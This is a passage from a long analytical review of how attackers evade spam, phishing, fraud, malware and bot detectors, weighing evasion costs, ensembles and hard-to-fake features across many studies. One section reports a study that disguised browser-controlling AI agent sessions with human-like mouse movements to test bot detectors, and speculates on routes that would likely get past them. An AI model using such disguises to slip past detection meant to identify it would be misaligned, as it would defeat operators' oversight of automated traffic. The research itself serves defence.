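In these experiments each added or altered word counted the same. The method could also use real prices instead of counts, which would make it favour features that are expensive to fake, but someone would have to estimate those prices. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* describes a simpler approach for program files, where an attacker can alter almost any feature by padding the file with useless sections. The researchers picked by hand features that are hard to change without the program's source code.

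### Ensembles and the missing comparison

An ensemble combines several classifiers into one detector. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the features and used a few of them, picked at random, to classify each case. The attacker could submit cases freely and see how they were classified.

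| Detector | Accuracy without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32% |
| Ensemble without the random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 36% |
| Ensemble without the selection of features | 91.7% | 51% |

Choosing the features mattered much more than choosing the classifiers at random, which is another reason to doubt that randomness helps much by itself. But the data consisted of 600 artificial cases with ten numerical features, and the researchers say this may not capture real applications. The subsets were also less varied than the name suggests, because each one took the top features from one of three rankings, so all the classifiers built from the same ranking shared its top feature.

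*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, warns that ensembles do not guarantee robustness, especially when their models have similar weaknesses.

Of nine studies that bear on the value of more diverse features, only one, by Allagan and colleagues, varied the kind of feature. It compared surface features, infrastructure features and the full set on phishing sites. Li and Vorobeychik, Zhang and colleagues, and Biggio and colleagues, who added tests to SpamAssassin in 2009, varied the number of features. In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, the number of matching features simply differed between emails. The other four studies, by Globerson and Roweis, Kolcz and Teo, Biggio and colleagues in 2010, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues, changed how a detector weights or divides its existing features.

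The case for keeping many features is therefore much better tested than the case for mixing sources, but it may be going out of date faster. Most of these experiments measured effort by the number of words or tests an attacker had to change. That was a fair measure when people edited spam by hand, but a language model can replace every word in a message with almost no effort, so a longer list of words then adds little protection.

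Using several sources also creates a problem when they disagree. According to *Certainly Bot Or Not?* (2025), a paper on detecting automated social media accounts, bots copy human features, so some kinds of data about an account suggest a person while others suggest a program. The proposed detector estimates how reliable each kind of data is and uses those estimates when combining them. This helps only if the detector can recognise the faked data as unreliable, and data copied closely from a real person may look more reliable than the rest.

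## When different kinds of feature fail together

Diverse features raise an attacker's costs only if work on one kind of feature does not clear another, which is the third premise of the argument for diversity. An operator might try to check this in past data by asking whether the features vary separately. Two features A and B are statistically independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. But the argument needs independence of cost, which holds if

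c(A and B) = c(A) + c(B)

where c is the least an attacker must spend to clear those features. A detector can have the first without the second. Suppose an operator sorts 1,000 past scam messages by two features.

| | Data-centre address | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| New account | 250 | 250 |
| Old account | 250 | 250 |

Half of the messages come from new accounts whichever address they use, so the two features are independent in the data. Then a seller starts offering old accounts bundled with the use of a home internet connection, and one purchase gets a scammer past both features. Nothing in the counts showed this was coming, because they only cover the period when scammers had to buy the two things separately. The counts will change once enough scammers buy the bundle, but by then scammers will have been paying the lower price for some time.

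Features that nearly always occur together can also require separate work to evade. Scammers may open an account and register a domain on the same day, so that a new account usually comes with a new domain. A scammer who switches to an older account still has a new domain. A developer who drops one of these features as redundant therefore removes a separate obstacle for scammers.

### What one purchase can clear

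With the behaviour feature added, the scam message scores 9, and getting it below 5 costs the scammer at least 7. Suppose a seller offers an old, unused account with a clean address for 3. Using that account removes 3 points, and new wording removes 2 more for a cost of 1, so the message passes at a total cost of 4. The behaviour feature still matches, because the account has not yet had its first hour of sending. A scammer who earns 5 per message would have given up at a cost of 7 but can now make a profit.

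The saving shrinks as a campaign grows. If the bought account and a clean address each last for 500 messages, and the older domain lasts much longer, every further 500 messages cost 3 with the bundle and 2 without it. The saving is then gone by the 2,000th message. In this example, the bundle is worth most to someone who makes a few valuable attempts, such as a payment fraudster.

Links between features can also make evasion harder. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) discuss attempts to make malicious PDF files look harmless to PDFrate, which measures 202 features of a file's structure and metadata. Many of these features overlap, so changing one shifted others, and the attackers could not build a file that exactly matched their harmless target profile. In such cases, getting past two features together takes more effort than the combined effort of getting past each one separately.

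### Hijacked accounts

A criminal who takes over someone's account gets its real age and history without building or imitating them. If the criminal works through malware on the owner's computer, the device and internet address are the owner's too. On a messaging service, the account also comes with the owner's contacts, who have good reason to trust messages from it.

In the running example, a message from a hijacked account does not trigger the account or address features, or the behaviour feature, which covers only an account's first hour of sending. The owner's first hour was years ago. Hijacking one account therefore removes 5 points across three kinds of feature. The message scores 4 and passes, even though it still has reused wording and a week-old domain.

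The operator can recover some of this by comparing the account with its past behavior. Suppose a new feature adds 2 points when an account sends fifty times its usual number of messages in an hour. The hijacked account then scores 6, and the scammer has to rewrite the text or slow down. In banking, the equivalent features are a first payment to a new recipient, an unusual amount, or a login from a device the customer has never used. A thief who can read the account's past transfers can imitate them, as the simulated criminals of Carminati and colleagues did, but usually has to steal less to do so.

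Account hijacking is common. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that members of the fraud-prevention service Cifas filed over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for that half of the year, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the rise. Stealing one code can be enough to hijack a payment card. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports that criminals in 2025 obtained one-time passcodes and used them to register digital wallets. Once a stolen card is in a wallet on the thief's phone, later payments may look as if they come from a device the customer has approved.

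Losses from remote banking fraud, in which criminals get into a customer's account online or by phone, fell by 27% in 2025 to £104.4 million, while the number of cases rose by 11% to 37,646. The average loss therefore fell by about a third, to roughly £2,800. These totals are consistent with banks noticing the fraud sooner, but also with thieves keeping transfers small to avoid notice, which would be a cost of evasion.

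### Payments that the victim makes

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades the account's owner to send the money. The customer may have banked there for ten years, and logs in as usual from home on a familiar phone, entering the correct passcode if the bank asks for one. Nearly every account and device feature is therefore genuine, and the scammer has no work to do beyond persuading the victim.

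| Kind of feature | Hijacked account | Payment the victim makes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The attacker writes it | The persuasion happens on a phone call or website the bank cannot see |
| Account | Genuine | Genuine |
| Network and infrastructure | Genuine if the attacker works through the owner's device | Genuine |
| Behaviour | May differ from the owner's habits | The owner's own, but perhaps under instruction |
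| Links to other accounts | The money or messages may go to unusual recipients | The receiving account may look suspicious |

These scams are growing while other payment fraud is not. In the first half of 2026, UK losses from payments that victims made themselves rose by 22% to £316 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Banks and other providers stopped a further £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, about 70% of the value attempted. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection, says criminals have moved from hacking systems to manipulating people. The figures fit that account, but they can't show whether the same criminals switched.

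Some behaviour features still help. A customer who stays on a long phone call while making a first payment to a stranger, and pauses before each step, may be following a scammer's instructions. UK Finance advises banks to look for such signs of manipulation before sending the money. PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) recommends a closer look at payments made with a valid login or the customer's approval.

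How much this helps probably depends on the scam. Fake sales made up about 69% of the cases in the first half of 2026 and cost victims roughly £690 each, an amount that is easy to mistake for ordinary shopping. Investment scams cost about £14,900 per case in 2025, so a bank has more to notice and more reason to interrupt the customer. Even so, losses from them rose by 40% that year.

Features of the receiving account look more promising, because the scammer has to supply that account and persuading the victim does nothing to improve it. A week-old account that receives money from six strangers and empties within the hour is suspicious however honest the senders are. Evading these features is therefore a separate cost, which criminals meet partly by recruiting money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts. Jadhav (2026), in *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection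 for record identity fraud*, reports a sharp rise in mule accounts. Open Banking (2026), the body behind the UK system that lets apps start bank payments, passes on firms' reports that fraudsters have been receiving money in business accounts. Large payments from strangers are normal for a business, so such an account can remove several reasons to suspect the recipient at once.

Features from other companies could also put a separate obstacle in the scammer's way. About 58% of the cases in the first half of 2026 in which victims made the payment themselves began on online platforms and 16% through telephone networks, where the scammer's advertisement or message is visible. UK Finance wants technology firms to share data and help pay for prevention. It has an interest in moving costs away from banks, but it is right that a bank alone lacks features drawn from that content.

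### What AI tools make cheaper

An AI tool can lower the cost of evasion without supplying the attacker with anything genuine. If a language model makes new wording free, the cost of evasion in the five-feature example falls only from 7 to 6, because the scammer still has to pay for the address and the domain. If the same tool also cut the cost of clearing the behaviour feature from 5 to 1, the scammer could change the wording, the behaviour and the address for 3. Lowering both costs together produces the larger saving.

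AI clearly lowers the cost of content. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports UK Finance's view that AI has lowered the barrier to entry by helping scammers polish messages, send them at scale and imitate celebrities or relatives. But wording, images and cloned voices are all content, which was already the cheapest kind of feature to change. A language model can't make a domain older or remove the behaviour cost in the example, which comes from sending slowly and reaching fewer people. Some behaviour features, however, measure how a user moves the mouse or types, and an AI agent might imitate those cheaply.

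Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* with 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude carried out web tasks in a Chrome browser, which it controlled through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. They compared these sessions with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and with simulated bots. Among detectors with only two classes, human and bot, a neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, two other models classified 34.5% and 30.0% as human, and a fourth caught them all.

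The researchers then trained detectors with a third class for agents and disguised the agents in stages.

| Level | What the agent did | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used no disguise | 1,025 |
| 2 | Followed curved mouse paths, with human-like clicks and pauses | 150 |
| 3 | Followed mouse paths from a neural network trained on human ones | 300 |
| 4 | Added small tremors and human timing to those paths | 300 |
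| 5 | Replayed real people's mouse movements, fitted to the page | 524 |

The three-class detectors caught every session at every level. Even with a real person's mouse path, Playwright does not produce the stream of small events that a physical mouse or scroll wheel does. The features seemed redundant, since the researchers could remove 15 of the 17 behaviour features without missing an agent.

However, the remaining signals all depend on how the automation tool creates its input. An attacker who sent clicks through the operating system, as some agents do, could change many of these signals at once. Choudhary and colleagues did not test this, but they expect it would probably evade their detector. So the study shows that copying mouse paths is not enough to evade the detector, but it does not show that human-like behaviour is hard to fake. The agents were also doing ordinary tasks such as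 filling in forms, so a service that flagged every agent would flag honest customers who use one.

Evidence from real fraud is much less direct. In the UK, losses from scams that impersonate banks or the police fell by 12% in 2025, though they might have been expected to rise if AI imitation were making every deception easier. Losses from romance scams rose by 23%. Banks' warnings may have offset any help from AI, and romance scams may have grown for other reasons. UK Finance's totals do not separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't, so they don't show how much easier AI makes any kind of fraud.

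### Attacking combined detectors together

When a detector joins its checks by OR, the costs of clearing them add up only if no change clears two checks at once. If the changes that clear one check also clear the others, the total can fall as low as

max(c₁, c₂, …, c_M)

the cost of clearing the hardest check alone. How close a real combination comes to the sum or to the maximum is something only a joint attack can measure.

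He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran such attacks on image recognition. They combined three detectors of doctored images, which different teams had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Their attacker knew all three and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would fool the classifier and every detector. The distortion needed rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

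He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. That conclusion is fair for images, where a distortion of 0.18 is as invisible as one of 0.11. But a fraudster pays for each change, so an increase of 60% could turn a profit into a loss. The experiment also does not show what happens when the checks use different kinds of information, because all three detectors examined the same picture.

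#### Disagreement as an alarm

Smutz and Stavrou proposed using a combined detector to pick out uncertain files for further analysis. They used PDFrate, a random forest whose score is the share of its decision trees that vote "malicious", and treated any score between 25% and 75% as uncertain. On 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious, the better-trained version of PDFrate caught every malicious file and marked about 0.5% of the harmless ones as uncertain.

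Then they tried 100 malicious files disguised by a method that used full knowledge of the other version of PDFrate. All 100 would have scored as clearly malicious before the disguise. Afterwards, 33 passed as harmless and 67 were rated uncertain. When the attacker lacked either the training data or knowledge of the classifier type, at most 10 passed.

Another attack did much better by hiding a complete malicious PDF in a compressed part of a harmless one. PDFrate did not unpack the inner file, so all 202 features described the harmless outer one. The better-trained version classified 81 of 100 such files as harmless, and the other version 93. Both versions scored the inner file at over 97% once it was extracted. Hiding the file had made every feature useless for detecting it, and adding more features of the outer file would not have helped.

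Smutz and Stavrou also tested what makes disagreement among classifiers useful. They combined 100 support vector machines and attacked them with files made to fool a single one. When each machine saw a random 10% of the features, the combination marked 92 to 99 of every 100 disguised files as malicious or uncertain. When each machine saw all the features but a random part of the training data, it caught none. This supports varying the features, but the result was sensitive to the share each machine saw. With 12.5% instead of 10%, the combination caught at most five files.

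He et al. tested an image classifier that treated disagreement among its specialist members as a warning, against an attacker who knew about the warning. For every test image, they found an altered version on which all the relevant members agreed on the same wrong answer. This took 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested a later defence that combines predictions from within one image classifier. A standard set of attacks succeeded 52% of the time, and an attack tailored to the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

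#### Newer tests on spam and malware

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues combined seven spam classifiers that had different designs but all read only the text of a message. They altered spam in several ways, including swapping letters for near-identical ones from other alphabets, and compared three rules for flagging it.

| Votes needed to flag a message | Unaltered spam caught | With extra characters | With lookalike letters |
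|---|---|---|---|
| A minority of the models | 99.7% | 98.2% | 85.0% |
| A majority | 89.0% | 35.0% | 17.6% |
| All seven | 51.0% | 4.6% | 2.0% |

The minority rule worked far better, but the researchers warn that it raises false positives. They recommend a stricter setting for traffic such as bank passcodes.

The models also tended to miss the same messages. The best three caught 33%, 41% and 72% of the spam with lookalike letters. If they had missed messages independently, about 11% would have got past all three, but 17% did. Adding the other four models reduced that only to 15%. One of the three, a neural network called BERT, caught 99.5% by itself after training on examples of this attack. Combining different models helped more when the training data didn't include the attack. A version of BERT trained on two other kinds of alteration caught 79.7% of the lookalike spam, and combining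 it with two different models raised that to 88.6%.

How a detector combines its members also matters. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that combinations of image-reading components were limited by the least robust one. Those components feed a single model, so corrupting one can spoil the answer. Checks joined by OR, where any one check can flag an item, do not have this weakness. Some detectors learn how much weight to give each member, and *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that this weighting also needs protection, or it may favour the weaker members.

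Other results are more encouraging. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), malware altered to evade one detector generally failed to evade others that read the file differently, for example as raw bytes or as a list of extracted properties. Those attacks targeted one detector at a time, but *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested joint attacks on groups of decision trees that made different predictions. The more trees an attack had to fool at once, the less effective it was against each one.

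*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) proposes pairing two malware detectors, each trained against a different style of attack, and flagging any file that either one detects as malware. The researchers have not yet built this combination, and they expect to need to check how many harmless files it flags.

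## The cheapest way past and features that are costly to fake

An attacker can choose the cheapest way past a detector, so a feature that is expensive to fake doesn't raise the cost of evasion if a cheaper way past leaves that feature unchanged. In the five-feature example, the cheapest way is to change the wording, address and domain, at a total cost of 7, and leave the new account and its first-hour behaviour as they are.

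If the operator makes old accounts ten times as expensive, the scammer's cost stays at 7, because the scammer wasn't buying one. Raising the cost of rewording from 1 to 3 helps more, because every low-cost disguise includes it.

| What the operator makes more expensive | Cheapest way past | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wording, address, domain | 7 |
| An old account, from 8 to 80 | Wording, address, domain | 7 |
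| Rewording, from 1 to 3 | Wording, address, domain | 9 |
| Rewording, from 1 to 20 | Address, domain, behaviour | 11 |

Raising the price of a change raises the total cost of evasion by the same amount, as long as that change belongs to the cheapest set that gets past the classifier. Once another set is cheaper, further increases have no effect. Rewording reaches that limit at a cost of 5. Lowering the price of a change outside the cheapest set reduces the cost of evasion only if it creates a new cheapest set. Here that happens when an old account costs less than 4, which is possible if the account is bought as part of a bundle.

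Adding points to the expensive feature makes its price affect the cost of evasion, but only up to a limit. If a new account scores 4 instead of 2, the scammer buys an old account, and evasion costs 11. But if the price of an old account then rises to 80, the scammer clears the other four features instead, for 12. The scammer has to buy an old account only if a new account scores 5, which is enough to flag the message by itself. Evasion then costs 83, but the detector also flags every honest newcomer.

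### What 30 features cost a phisher

Allagan and colleagues, whose four phishing detectors all had a median evasion cost of 2, worked out the cheapest disguise for each site. Every feature in their data has three possible values: typical of phishing, neutral, or typical of honest sites. The simulated phisher could move a feature only towards the honest value, at these prices:

| Features | Examples | One step | Phishing to honest | Time it takes |
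|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where the page's links lead, its security certificate | 1 | 2 | Hours to days |
| In between | How long the domain's registration runs | 3 | 6 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, traffic | 4 | 8 | Weeks to months |

The search for a way past the detector starts from the original site and always extends the cheapest combination of changes it has not yet tried, so the first combination that passes is the cheapest. The researchers ran this search, up to a total cost of 18, on 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught, then repeated it for detectors with fewer features.

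| Features the detector used | Accuracy without an attack | Median evasion cost | Share of changes that fell on the three most-changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 92.7% to 96.5% | 2 | 82% to 96% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | 86.9% to 90.4% | 2 | 97% to 100% |
| Seven surface features | 86.2% to 87.1% | 1 | 88% to 100% |

When the classifier used all 30 features, the phisher rarely needed to change more than three: the page's links, its certificate and where its forms send what visitors type. The other 27 were mostly irrelevant to evasion, like the account age in the scam example.

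Using the eight-feature detector would have lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points without raising the median cost of evasion. Most of its features take weeks to change, but one was the certificate, and a phisher can get a free certificate the same day. At least 97% of the cheapest evasions began with that step.

Only blocking the easiest way past the classifiers helped. When phishers had no time to make infrastructure look fully honest, 17% to 19% of sites could not get past three of the eight-feature models. The certificates of these sites already looked honest, so the phisher had no easy improvement left to make. Sites with a poor certificate still got past at a median evasion cost of 1 to 2, and every site got past logistic regression. With all 30 features, every site could still evade detection under the same assumption, because the phisher had other surface features to change.

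The researchers also treated the certificate as a change that takes weeks. The median rose to 3 for the eight-feature detector but stayed at 2 for the full one. Similarly, in the scam example, making one item more expensive only helps until the scammer finds a substitute.

### Could a better classifier raise the cost?

Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can lift the cost above this floor unless someone changes the features or the prices. They support this with a short proof. Let c be the price of the cheapest single change, and let α be the share of detected sites that one such change is enough to free. Then

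P(evasion cost ≤ c) ≥ α

and if α is at least one half, the median cost is at most c. This is true, but it says little more than its assumption. The share α is a property of the classifier, and nothing in the proof stops a different classifier from having a smaller one. A classifier that receives all 30 features can give the surface ones no weight, and then no change at a price of 1 frees anything. It would probably be less accurate, but it would still be a classifier with the same features at the same prices.

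The choice of classifier can still matter at the measured shares. With all 30 features α was about 31%, and with the eight it was 28%, or 15% when infrastructure could not become fully honest. The share exceeded one half only with the seven surface features, where it was 62%, so the proof explains the median only in that case. In the other cases, the agreement among the four models was observed but does not follow from the proof. The models did differ below the median. At least a quarter of the sites got past logistic regression at a cost of 1, while fewer than a quarter got past each of the other three at that cost.

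All four models were trained on data in which nobody was adapting to them, so their agreement is weak evidence about detectors built to resist evasion. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* aims to train detectors with the property that the proof assumes is absent. If the detector is at least 98% confident that a Twitter account or link is spam, no change to a single low-cost feature, however large, may make it classify that account or link as legitimate. For these detections, α is zero. Eight of the low-cost features form four pairs, each counting the same item in two ways. Because the same work would change both features in a pair, a confident detection must also hold when both change. Less confident detections don't have this protection, and a spammer who changes several unrelated features can still get through.

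One of Allagan and colleagues' price tests also suggests that the classifier matters. They multiplied all the surface prices by four, making surface changes as expensive as infrastructure changes and more expensive than those in the group in between. The median cost rose to 8, yet 82% of the changes were still to the same three features. Low prices can't explain that, because the phisher could have changed cheaper features. More likely, the model, a set of decision trees, had put most of its weight on those three because they had best separated past phishing sites from honest ones.

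The numbers may not apply to phishing today. The data come from a public 2015 collection that lacks newer signals, such as how closely a page resembles a known brand's. The researchers estimated the effort needed to change each feature, and nobody has checked those estimates against what phishers actually spend. The phisher they modelled also could not add harmless material to a page, which would have made some disguises easier. The order of the estimates is much more likely to hold than their size, since editing a page is easier than ageing a domain in any year.

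### Features that depend on other people

A feature can be hard to fake because it depends on people the attacker doesn't control. Yang, Harkreader and Gu built detectors around this idea in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*. They collected about 486,000 of the roughly 190 million accounts Twitter had then and identified 2,060 spammers, all of whom had posted links to malicious sites. When they rebuilt four published detectors and ran them on these accounts, the best missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst about 40%.

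The spammers' tactics were cheap. They bought followers from websites, swapped followers with the websites' other customers, or created fake accounts to follow their own. They posted famous quotations between the malicious links, which lowered the share of their tweets that contained a link. They also used software to reword one message into hundreds of versions. The spammers that the four detectors missed had follower counts much closer to those of ordinary users than other spammers did. This is consistent with deliberate disguise, but a detector that uses follower counts will tend to miss accounts with ordinary counts, however they got their followers.

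Many detectors used the ratio of accounts followed to followers, because spammers follow thousands of strangers and few of them follow back. Spammers could lower this ratio by buying followers, which eight websites sold for $4.90 to $49 per 1,000. A spammer with 1,000 followers can follow 2,000 accounts and keep the ratio at 2.

Yang and colleagues defined the robustness of a feature as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

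where C(F) is the cost of evading feature F and P(F) is the spammer's profit from doing so. They couldn't measure most of these quantities, so they argued each case and rated the features low, medium or high. The text counts 24 features, though the table lists 25.

| Feature | How a spammer can change it | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of followers | Buy them | Low |
| Share of tweets with links | Post harmless tweets in between | Low |
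| Average popularity of the accounts it follows | Follow a few celebrities | Low |
| Share of the accounts it follows that follow back | Persuade many strangers to follow back | Medium |
| Share of tweets posted by unregistered software | Post through the website instead | Medium |
| Number of accounts followed, divided by their median popularity | Follow popular accounts about half the time | High |
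| Whether its contacts know one another | Choose victims from the same social circles | High |
| Age of the account | Buy an old one | High |

The two popularity features differ only in that one is a mean and the other a median. Suppose a spammer follows 1,000 accounts with 50 followers each. Following one celebrity with 10 million raises the mean to about 10,000 but leaves the median at 50. To raise the median, about half of the accounts the spammer follows must belong to popular people, who are poor targets, so the spam becomes less effective.

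The rating for account age seems too high. Yang and colleagues call old accounts very expensive because bidding on one with over 1,390 followers had reached $1,550. That price includes the followers, and a spammer may need only the age. The medium rating for posting software may also be too high now. It was based on the labour of posting through the website, which an AI agent that can operate a browser can probably do cheaply.

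Adding ten new features to eight existing ones raised the share of spammers a random forest caught from 73.7% to 84.8% and lowered its false positive rate from 1.3% to 0.4%. With three other learning methods, detection rose by 8 to 16 percentage points. On 3,500 fresh accounts, a detector with all 18 features flagged 70, of which 37 posted spam, 25 looked like pushy advertisers and 8 were mistakes. Features that are hard to fake did not reduce accuracy here, but they take more computing because the social network around each account is large, and Yang and colleagues had to estimate some of these features from samples.

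Still, spammers had no reason yet to respond to the new features. The most robust features were also not the most useful. On three statistical measures, the feature based on median popularity ranked 16th or 17th out of 18, while the share of tweets posted by unregistered software ranked first on two measures and third on the other. A learning program trained only on past data would therefore rely on the software feature.

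### Twenty thousand features from an account's neighbours

Facebook took the idea much further. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector of abusive accounts that the company had been running for more than two years. It uses over 20,000 features describing an account's friends, groups, devices and IP addresses, and whatever those are linked to in turn. A spammer can choose how many friend requests to send but has little control over how many their friends send or how old those friends' accounts are.

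The designers left out the account's own features. One experimental version had relied so heavily on whether a user posted links that it flagged almost everyone who did. Spammers could also have evaded it by putting the link's address in an image.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks. At a setting where 95% of the accounts it flagged were truly abusive, it caught half of the abusive ones. A model based on each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% at any setting. Neighbour features explain only part of the improvement, because the new detector also learned from millions of rough labels that the simpler model wasn't trained on. A version trained on the rough labels alone caught 22%.

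To estimate the detector's effect on the whole site, Facebook had people check 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day for a month. On average, 3.8% were abusive. Adding back the accounts that the detector had removed gave 5.2%, so the detector cut abusive accounts by an estimated 27%. This estimate may be too high, because a spammer who keeps replacing removed accounts is counted once for each one removed. It may also be too low if some spammers gave up, because the accounts they would otherwise have opened aren't counted.

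An attacker could also try to fake the neighbours by creating hundreds of accounts that befriend one another. Xu and colleagues argue that an isolated cluster is itself suspicious, and that a cluster linked to real users brings in those users' features, because the detector uses features from accounts two steps away. This is a good answer for fake accounts, but a hijacked account already has its owner's real friends, so the detector has to rely on other links, such as a device that the thief uses for several stolen accounts.

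The detector uses 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, although removing abusive accounts saved more than that. It has little information about accounts with few connections, which Xu and colleagues accept because such accounts do less harm. They do not report how much accuracy they lost by leaving out the accounts' own features.

#### What would have revealed adaptation

Xu and colleagues found no sign that attackers had adapted. Over the month, at least 97% of the accounts the detector flagged were abusive, and the estimated share of abuse it caught held steady. Before the detector launched, attackers had sometimes got around new detection systems within hours. Facebook had received no reports of this since the launch.

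The daily samples were large enough to show a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point from one week to the next, so the evidence for stability within the month is good. But the detector may have been running for up to two years when the month began, and attackers who could adapt may have already done so. The line would be flat whether they had finished adapting or had never adapted. Xu and colleagues describe a cycle in which attackers and Facebook respond to each other until they reach an equilibrium. The same curve starting at the detector's launch would have been much more informative.

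Facebook also retrains the detector regularly, which can hide adaptation. The company could have kept an old copy running silently beside the current one. If the old copy caught fewer and fewer abusive accounts while the current one held steady, the abuse was changing. To tell whether attackers were changing it on purpose, the company could have looked at the abusive accounts that got through. Reviewers were finding about 760 of these a day (3.8% of 20,000). If, over time, those accounts had older friends and shared fewer devices, spammers were probably learning to fake their neighbourhoods.

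Xu and colleagues point out that small trials can't settle the question. An attacker who loses only a few accounts has no reason to change methods, so a new detector looks better in a trial than after a full launch. Facebook sometimes delays action against a random group of flagged accounts to see whether they go on to commit abuse. The delay helps check for false positives, but it can't reveal attackers who have learned to avoid being flagged.

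### Features that an attack cannot do without

Some features are hard to remove because the attack stops working without them. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call these features conserved and look for them in malicious PDF files. One detector they studied, SL2013, checks for 6,087 structural elements, and they found that eight were conserved. Most of the eight relate to the hidden program that does the damage.

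EvadeML attacks a detector by randomly inserting, deleting and swapping parts of a malicious file. It runs each version in a sealed test environment to confirm that the file still does harm, then makes more versions from the most promising ones. SL2013 withstood the attack for 16 of 100 files, while a detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood it for all 100.

That detector was too inaccurate to use. On ordinary files, it missed 11% of malicious files and flagged 4% of harmless ones, since many harmless files contain the same elements. Standard statistical selection would not have found these features either. When Tong and colleagues let a program pick the eight most useful features, only three were conserved.

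Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping every feature and refitting the detector against a simulated attacker, as Li and Vorobeychik had done with spam filters. In one version the attacker could edit any feature value, and in the other it had to leave the conserved features alone.

| Training | Files on which SL2013 withstood EvadeML | Files on which Hidost, a later version, withstood EvadeML |
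|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Against an attacker who could edit every feature | 62% | 70% |
| Against an attacker who could not edit conserved features | 87% | 100% |

Training against the restricted attacker produced the better detector, probably because no training was wasted on disguises that would break the file. Accuracy on ordinary files barely fell, except at settings that allow almost no false positives. At those settings both detectors did somewhat worse, and the loss was clearer for the one trained against an attacker who could edit everything.

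Conserved features help only if the detector's software reads them correctly. The PDF format allows element names to be written as numeric codes, which one version of PDFRate did not decode. Tong and colleagues used these codes to disguise the telltale names, and the files still worked. A detector that used only conserved features then caught none of the files, while the one trained on all features with the conserved ones held fixed still caught 98%. Attackers can therefore easily hide some features that they can't remove, which is a reason to keep other features alongside the conserved ones.

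Tong and colleagues suggest links and attachments as the equivalent features for spam, but so much legitimate mail contains links that their presence alone is almost no evidence of spam. Links and attachments would be useful in training, to rule out disguises that a real phisher could not use.

### Training with unequal costs

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assigns every feature different costs for raising and lowering it. The paper studies links in Twitter spam, which usually redirect the reader through a chain of other addresses before the harmful page. Adding a hashtag costs almost nothing, but spreading the harmful pages over more servers is expensive because spammers need hosts who ignore complaints.

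Each price sets how far an attacker can move a feature, for example by 12% of its largest value if the change is almost free and not at all if it is very expensive. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "more than five hashtags?", and ordinary training picks the test that best separates spam from honest cases. For each possible test, Chen and colleagues' method first finds every training case that an attacker could push across the cut-off. It places each of those cases on whichever side makes the test separate the two groups less well, then picks the test that still separates them best. Training therefore favours tests that are hard to dodge, even if they are a little less accurate on past data.

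The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average cost of the cheapest disguise, where moving an almost free feature across its whole range costs 1.

| What the training assumed about the attacker | Accuracy | Honest cases flagged | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Every feature moves by up to 3% | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Free features move by up to 8%, others less | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
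| Free features move by up to 12%, others less | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Free features move by up to 32%, others less | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

Chen and colleagues highlight the 12% version, which made evasion 10.6 times as expensive, but the 8% version looks like the better choice. It made evasion 9.9 times as expensive and flagged half as many honest cases, though still more than twice as many as ordinary training did. Both versions beat training that treated all features alike, so accounting for differences in cost between features helped. Training against too strong an assumed attacker gave worse results on every measure, perhaps because few cut-offs remain useful when the attacker can move most cases across most of them.

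The multiple is large mainly because the starting cost was so low. A cost of 0.106 is equivalent to moving one almost free feature by about a tenth of its range, which a spammer may still be able to do easily. The detectors also have different false positive rates, and an operator who raised the threshold to bring the rate back to 0.89% would lose some of the gain. The costs are again the researchers' estimates, based on ranking features as negligible, low, medium or high in cost.

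### Features that lose their value

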